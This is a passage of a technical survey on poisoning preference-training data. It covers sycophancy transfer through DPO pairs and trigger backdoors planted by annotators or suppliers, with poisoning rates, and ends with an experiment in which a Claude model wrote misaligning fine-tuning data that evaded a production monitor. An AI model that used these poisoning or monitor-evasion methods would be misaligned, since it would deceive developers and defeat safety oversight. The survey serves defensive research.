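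The effect also occurs with preference data. In another experiment, they had a model answer each question twice, once with an instruction to love owls and once without. They labeled the answer given with the instruction as the winner and ran DPO on the pairs. Small adapters again passed on the trait more strongly than full training. The Olmo 3 pairs that label a large model's answer as better than a small model's have the same structure, although nobody meant them to pass on a trait.

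*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports how often models gave in when told that their correct answers to factual questions were wrong. DPO raised the rate for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from 12% to 32%. The model that wrote the winning responses gave in 22.5 times as often as the one that wrote the losing responses. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, and swapping the winners and losers lowered it to 0.6%.

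They repeated the experiment with 15 pairs of response-writing models. The log of the ratio of the two models' rates explained 76% of the variation in how often the trained model gave in. Larger models tend to be more capable and more sycophantic, so some of this correlation may reflect other differences between the models. Six other training methods that compare winners with losers had about the same effect as DPO or a stronger one. Ordinary training on the winners alone had less than half the effect, which suggests that much of the trait comes from the contrast between the two responses.

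Reading the records would not have revealed the problem. Only 4% contain more than one exchange, and a search found 11 in which a user corrects a fact, none of which shows the behaviour in the test. Removing up to 60,000 records flagged by a data-attribution method made little difference, although the same method works for other unwanted behaviours.

### A small change in every record

Suppose a trait changes the distribution of each response by a KL divergence of 0.01. Even the best possible detector, given one response, could then tell whether it came from the affected model or a clean one at most 54% of the time. Over 10,000 responses, the divergence adds up to 100, which is overwhelming evidence. This is why Hu and colleagues could recover the teacher's instruction from number lists even though no single list shows it. In their main test, SALVE named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts.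 It also worked on data from Llama 3 models, whose students showed almost no change in behaviour after the usual training. Some of those students acquired the trait when the researchers trained them slightly differently, so one student that seems normal doesn't prove that the data is clean.

As with a bias that all annotators share, there is no bad fraction for a contamination model to describe or for trimming to remove.

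An ambiguity set describes the size of the change better. A KL radius of 0.01 per response is enough to include a clean version of the generator. But DRO optimizes for the distributions in the set with the highest training loss, and that loss has no term for sycophancy or owls. The set also contains versions of the generator with more of the trait, and nothing directs the learner toward the clean one. A group-based set does no better if the same model wrote the winning responses in every group.

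Using more models to write responses can again confine the problem to a fraction of the data. If 20 unrelated models each write 5% of the winners and one has a hidden trait, only 5% of the winners come from that model. Knowing which model wrote each response then helps in the same way as knowing who labeled each record. Adding models doesn't solve the problem for traits that most capable models share. The GPT-judged half of the Olmo 3 data drew on 23 models, and training on it alone still increased sycophantic agreement, though by less than half as much as the full dataset did.

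If the same model wrote both responses, there would be no difference between sources, and the trait could pass only through the judge's choices. Developers who want to learn from a stronger model can't do this, but they can test the response-writing models for known traits before using them. In the sycophancy experiments, such tests would have predicted the trained model's behavior fairly well. For traits that nobody thought to test for, developers would have to rely on methods like SALVE that examine the dataset as a whole.

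## Poisoned records and hidden triggers

An attacker who can write whole preference records can plant a backdoor. They put an unusual word or phrase, called a trigger, into the records' prompts and teach the model to misbehave when it appears. The model behaves normally on all other prompts, so ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor. This attack isn't open to someone who can only reverse existing labels, as in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*.

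### Annotators who plant a trigger

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) gave an early demonstration. The attacker is an annotator who writes prompts and labels model-written responses. The attacker adds a trigger word to harmful requests and marks the more harmful response as the better one. Rando and Tramèr simulated this by altering part of Anthropic's HH dataset, then trained 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. The table shows how often the smaller reward model gave the safe response the higher reward.

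| Records poisoned | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 73% |
| 0.5% | 75% | 43% |
| 3% | 74% | 38% |
| 5% | 74% | 28% |
| 10% | 74% | 27% |

With 5% of the records poisoned, the reward model matches the attacker's labels on 72% of triggered prompts and honest annotators' labels on 74% of ordinary ones. It fits the false labels about as well as the true ones because it can use the trigger to distinguish them. Methods that rely on high loss to detect false labels, such as trimming and Dr. DPO, therefore detect few of them once the model has learned the trigger.

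Getting the backdoor from the reward model into the language model was harder, because during reinforcement learning the language model has to produce something harmful before the reward model can reward it. The attacker generally had to control about 5% of the data, or some 2,100 of 42,500 records, for the backdoor to appear. Controlling 3% was enough if training ran twice as long or if the attacker kept to a single topic, although the single-topic backdoor rarely carried over to other topics. Rando and Tramèr thought 5% might be impractical for a real attacker. They suggested that RLHF is robust to some poisoning because it already has to handle disagreement among annotators.

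In *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024), the attacker also supplies responses and doesn't use a trigger. They add records to a public dataset in which the winning response mentions a chosen subject, such as Coca Cola or refugees, in a chosen tone. These records made up 1% of Stanford Human Preferences and a little under 5% of the helpfulness part of HH. After the attack, the reward model preferred a response with such a mention to the annotators' original choice in 88% of comparisons on HH, up from 22%, and in 90% on the Stanford data, up from 65%. Much of the preference on the Stanford data was therefore there before the attack. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs didn't change.

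Baumgärtner and colleagues then had a language model write 32 responses to each prompt and trained it on the one with the highest reward. In most cases, a single round at least doubled how often the model produced the attacker's message. The planted records were hard to detect because their responses closely resembled the originals. Using separate data for the reward model and the language model weakened the attack.

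More recent attacks don't need a fixed trigger. In *GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the trigger is any angry remark that accompanies a violent request. The attacker alters 1% or 10% of the safety records, adding varied angry remarks to violent requests and reversing the labels. After DPO with 1% of the records poisoned, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gave harmful answers to 72% of violent requests with angry remarks it hadn't seen in training. With 10% poisoned, it gave harmful answers to 86%. On normal prompts, the rates were 24% and 28%, respectively.

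The angry remarks account for only part of that. A model that Dutta and colleagues poisoned with Rando and Tramèr's trigger word, without training it on the angry remarks, still answered about half of the angry requests harmfully. The anger-based attack therefore adds about 24 percentage points at 1% and 34 at 10%. It is still more worrying than the trigger word in one respect, because angry users can set off the backdoor without knowing it exists.

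The attack also worked with reinforcement learning, where poisoning 1% of the data made a 3-billion-parameter Llama model give harmful answers to 66% of the unseen angry requests. That poisoning rate is well below Rando and Tramèr's 5%, though they also found a narrow attack easier. Dutta and colleagues tried six existing defences on a smaller model with 10% of its data poisoned. The best, which merges the model with others, reduced the attack's success rate from 76% to 53%. GPT-5.2 got better at spotting the poisoned records when told more about the trigger, but a developer wouldn't normally have that information.

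### Why a good average can hide a backdoor

These results seem to contradict a natural argument that a small fraction of bad records can do only a little harm. The argument has four premises.

1. At most a fraction ε of the records is bad.
2. A robust method keeps the model's average loss on clean data close to the best possible.
3. Users' prompts come from the same distribution as the clean data.
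4. If the average loss is close to the best possible, the model does little harm on any kind of prompt.

Premise 1 is an assumption about the attacker. The contamination theorems prove premise 2, each under its own conditions, and some prove it even for strong contamination. The argument fails at premises 3 and 4.

Premise 4 fails because rare prompts hardly affect an average. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1, a theorem limits the average excess loss to 0.02, and the trigger appears in 0.1% of prompts. If the model fails completely on every triggered prompt, the average rises by at most 0.001, a twentieth of what the theorem allows. To guarantee an excess loss below 0.1 on triggered prompts, the theorem would have to limit the average excess to 0.0001. If the error floor is √ε, ignoring constants, that limit allows at most one bad record in 100 million.

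Premise 3 fails because the attacker decides when to use the trigger. If no honest user ever types it, it never appears in the clean distribution, so a model can have the best possible average loss and still have a working backdoor. The trigger begins to appear in inputs when the attacker uses it or tells other people about it.

The argument is much stronger when the attacker wants to make the model worse for everybody, because that damage shows up in the average.

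### Whether an ambiguity set can cover the trigger

DRO gives little protection against this problem, even though it covers distributions other than the clean one, because the distributions in an uncertainty set of ordinary size make a rare trigger only slightly more common. The table shows the KL radius an adversary needs to increase the frequency of a trigger that starts in 0.1% of prompts.

| Share of prompts with the trigger | KL radius needed |
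|---|---|
| 2.3% | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.37 |
| 50% | 2.8 |
| 100% | 6.9 |

The last figure is ln 1000 because the adversary has to multiply the weight of those prompts by 1,000. A KL radius that large is useless for a set over whole records, since a radius of 0.22 already allows every 80% preference to become a tie. If the trigger never occurs in the reference distribution, no finite radius is enough.

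In practice the developer centres the set on the training data, which may already contain the trigger. If 1% of the records are poisoned, a radius of ln 100, or about 4.6, lets the adversary put all the weight on them. Those records label the harmful response as better, so giving them more weight teaches the model the backdoor faster.

A Wasserstein set suits the problem better, at least in theory. If adding a short phrase to a prompt moves a record a distance of 0.1, as paraphrasing did in the earlier example, a radius of 0.05 lets the adversary add the trigger to half of all prompts while keeping their honest labels. A model with the backdoor would have a high loss on those records, so minimising the worst-case loss would remove the backdoor. But the learner would first have to find the trigger among all possible short phrases, and Wasserstein DPO is unlikely to do so because it considers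 only slight changes in wording.

### Does the fraction matter, or the count?

If an attacker has to poison 5% of the data, they must plant 500 records among 10,000 but 50,000 among a million. Collecting more data would then be a good defence against someone who can plant only a few hundred. It doesn't help if the attack needs only a fixed number of poisoned records.

For pretraining, the evidence suggests that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones saw proportionally more clean text. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to teach a model to write gibberish after a trigger, but 100 were not.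 For the largest models, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers. They taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. *SilentCall* (2026), which studies backdoors that make AI agents issue hidden tool calls, reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, and 750 was almost half of the smallest dataset. Reliable backdoors became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples, and the poisoned fraction had no steady effect.

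A small calculation shows why the count might matter for a backdoor. Suppose a linear reward model prefers the safe response by 1.5 and also has a weight w that favours the harmful response when the trigger is present. Clean records don't contain the trigger, so they can't hold w down, but a penalty of (λ/2)w² can. With N poisoned records, training settles where

$$N\,\sigma(1.5-w)=\lambda w$$

The harmful response overtakes the safe one when w passes 1.5, which happens once N exceeds 3λ. If λ is 10, that takes just over 30 records, whether there are 10,000 clean records or ten million. If the developer strengthens the penalty in proportion to the size of the dataset, the attacker needs to poison a fixed fraction of it. An attacker who wants to change the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts needs more poisoned records as the dataset grows, as with targeted label flips.

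Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, study that kind of general change. Their attacker knows everything about the task, can create a pair with any desired difference in features, and wants training to produce a particular target policy. For one-step tasks and RLHF with the usual penalty for drift, the attacker needs to add at most about

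$$\frac{\lambda\lVert\omega^\dagger\rVert^2+2\bar n\,\lVert\omega^\dagger\rVert}{0.28}$$

records, where n̄ is the number of clean records, ω† is a set of reward weights that leads to the target policy, and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. If ω† has length 0.1 and there are 10,000 clean records, this comes to about 7,200. Their bound for DPO also grows roughly in proportion to the clean data.

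These formulas give a sufficient number of records, but the attacker may need far fewer. The paper's lower bound for DPO doesn't rule this out, because it subtracts n̄ and falls below zero for large datasets.

Nika and colleagues also conclude that the further the target policy is from the reference model, the better DPO resists poisoning relative to RLHF. Experiments with triggers mostly suggest that DPO is more vulnerable. Dutta and colleagues found it slightly easier to poison than reinforcement learning, which they say agrees with earlier work. The results likely differ because the theory assumes reinforcement learning finds the best policy for the poisoned reward, while in practice the model may seldom try the harmful responses that would earn that reward.

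### How far the pretraining result carries over

None of the experiments above held the number of poisoned preference records fixed while adding clean ones, so they don't establish whether an attack depends more on the number of poisoned records or on their fraction of the dataset. Souly and colleagues note that earlier work on poisoning after pretraining, including Rando and Tramèr's, didn't examine how the mix of clean and poisoned data affects the attack. Still, Rando and Tramèr suggest that the fraction matters more. Two passes of reinforcement learning with 3% poisoning produced a weaker backdoor than one pass with 5%, although the model saw more poisoned prompts in total. But the second pass repeated the same records instead of adding new ones, and the size of the dataset never changed.

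For large datasets, it matters whether an attacker has to poison a fixed share of the records or a fixed number. If the attacker needs 5%, Olmo 3's 260,000 preference records would have to include 13,000 bad ones. If about 2,100 are enough whatever the size of the dataset, the attacker would need to poison only 0.8% of those records.

The exact number probably won't carry over from pretraining to preference training, because the objectives differ. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning directly raise the probability of the poisoned text, while DPO raises it only relative to another response. A model trained by DPO can therefore learn to rank the attacker's responses higher even if it usually doesn't write them. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports this result for two models trained by DPO on HH data in which 10% of the pairs were poisoned. After training, a Pythia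 model gave the attacker's preferred response the higher probability in 98.7% of pairs, up from 6.5%, and a Qwen model did so in 99.6%, up from 1.3%. When the models wrote their own responses, the attack succeeded only 30% of the time for Pythia and 7% for Qwen.

An attack's success also depends on which records the attacker poisons. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, keeping the trigger, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples the same. The attack's success rate ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which examples were poisoned. An experiment that poisons examples at random may therefore badly underestimate an attacker who can choose among them.

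A cautious developer should plan for a fixed number of poisoned preference records, because a bigger dataset offers no protection if an attack's success depends on that number rather than on the poisoned share of the data. Dropping preference labels doesn't remove the risk. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that a small amount of poisoned data can plant a backdoor even when training rewards only answers that a program can check.

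### Two weak attacks on one model

A developer may get example answers for fine-tuning from one supplier and preference records from another. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to Llama 3 8B and three Qwen3 models when an attacker poisons both.

Poisoning 90 (2%) of the 4,500 fine-tuning examples of refusing harmful requests made the attack succeed over 90% of the time before preference training. Training on clean preference data, with either DPO or reinforcement learning, then reduced its success rate to nearly zero.

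When the attacker poisoned only the preference data for the smallest Qwen model, DPO needed 2% poisoned pairs before the attack always worked, while reinforcement learning produced no meaningful backdoor even at 5%. When the attacker used the same trigger in both the refusal examples and the preference pairs, poisoning 0.5% of the refusals (about 22) and no more than 1% of the pairs was enough for nearly complete success with DPO. With reinforcement learning, poisoning 2% of the refusals and 5% of the pairs also brought the backdoor back. The clean preference training seems to have suppressed the backdoor without removing it.

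Each dataset appears safe on its own, which Sanderson and colleagues call the "single-attacker illusion". Their results also make Rando and Tramèr's 5% figure harder to interpret, because Rando and Tramèr had poisoned the fine-tuning data as well. Rando and Tramèr write that the attack works without poisoning that data, but it didn't in Sanderson and colleagues' tests with reinforcement learning.

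A developer who sets a separate contamination limit for each of two suppliers can miss an attack that stays under both limits. Testing the model after each training stage isn't enough either, because a backdoor that seems gone can return when the model trains on a little more poisoned data.

### Clean data that makes the poison work

Adding clean data can create a backdoor that the poisoned data didn't produce on its own. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows this with supervised fine-tuning data, using the kind of number lists that passed a preference for owls from one model to another in the work on subliminal learning.

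Researchers told a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 number lists for prompts from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for users with other names or no name, which reduced the poisoned share of the data from 100% to less than 5%. A copy trained on the combined data answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps as on the combined data had no effect.

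Clarke and colleagues propose that the clean lists provide a contrast. In the poisoned data, the name Michael and the number task always appear together, so training can link German to either. It favours the task, which has a stronger influence on the model than one name does. Ordinary questions don't involve number lists, so no German appears. The clean lists contain the task without the German trait, which leaves the name as the better explanation. In a simple regression model of this process, the share of the trait that shows up when a question contains the name is

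$$L=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)}$$

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely their tasks match, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. If a is 50 and c is 1,500, the paper's illustrative values, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give 3%. Adding 5,000 closely matched clean examples raises this to 63%, and adding 100,000 instead raises it to 76%.

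The effect also occurs outside number lists. In another test, the researchers fine-tuned the model on examples of cheating on a task's grading criteria, with an instruction that asked for this behaviour. Under the same instruction, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time, up from 4.3% before training. When the researchers replaced 80% of the examples with clean ones, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under a normal instruction, the rate stayed at 4.5%.

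The effect has limits. In the German experiment, the Qwen model needed at least about 500 poisoned lists to learn the backdoor, and it didn't learn it when general instruction data was added instead of clean number lists. The language-model tests used two small models and mostly trained adapters. The training data was example answers, not preference pairs, so whether the effect occurs in DPO is an open question.

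The result means that a developer can't clear a supplier's records just by training a test model on them, because records that are harmless alone may be harmful in the final mixture. A better test would be to train a model on the mixture and compare its responses to prompts with and without the supplier's distinctive features. The developer would have to repeat this test after adding more clean data.

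Knowing where records came from is useful, but showing the model this information can be dangerous. If one supplier's prompts have their own template or tag, the model can learn that feature as the trigger by contrast with similar records from honest suppliers. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such features before mixing the data, though they haven't tested this. A developer can keep the supplier's name in a separate field that the model never sees, and still use it to compare suppliers or remove one supplier's records.

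### Records written to pass the filter

Many developers screen training data for harmful content. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this defence at Anthropic in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*. They told a Claude model to write fine-tuning data that would misalign a small research model but pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. The test deliberately favoured Claude, which could practise against the monitor. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the misaligned behaviour in fiction and role-play.

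Voss (2026), in *Claude Safety Bypass Fooled Anthropic's Monitor Every Time*, adds that the data exploited a threshold the monitor applied to each record separately, and that the researchers reproduced the misalignment in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and in Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model.

A monitor's measured detection rate doesn't apply to records that an attacker has already tested against a copy of it. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of harmful records. If an attacker submits 10,000 without testing them, about 100 get through. With a copy of the monitor, the attacker can write a million, discard the 990,000 it catches and submit the other 10,000, all of which pass even though the monitor is no less accurate than before.

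A threshold for each record also misses small changes spread over many records. SALVE might find such a pattern, although an attacker could practise evading SALVE too. Keeping the monitor private and limiting what suppliers learn about rejected records would make such practice harder, because a contractor who receives a score for every rejected record can gradually learn what passes.

Balcells Obeso and colleagues also tested fine-tuning data, not preference records, but developers who screen preference records one at a time face the same problem. Judging data by its source helps only if the developer checks more than which model wrote it. Many developers would trust Claude to write training data, yet here it wrote harmful data because researchers told it to. A developer who buys synthetic records therefore also needs to know who wrote the instructions and whether that person could test the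 results against the filter.
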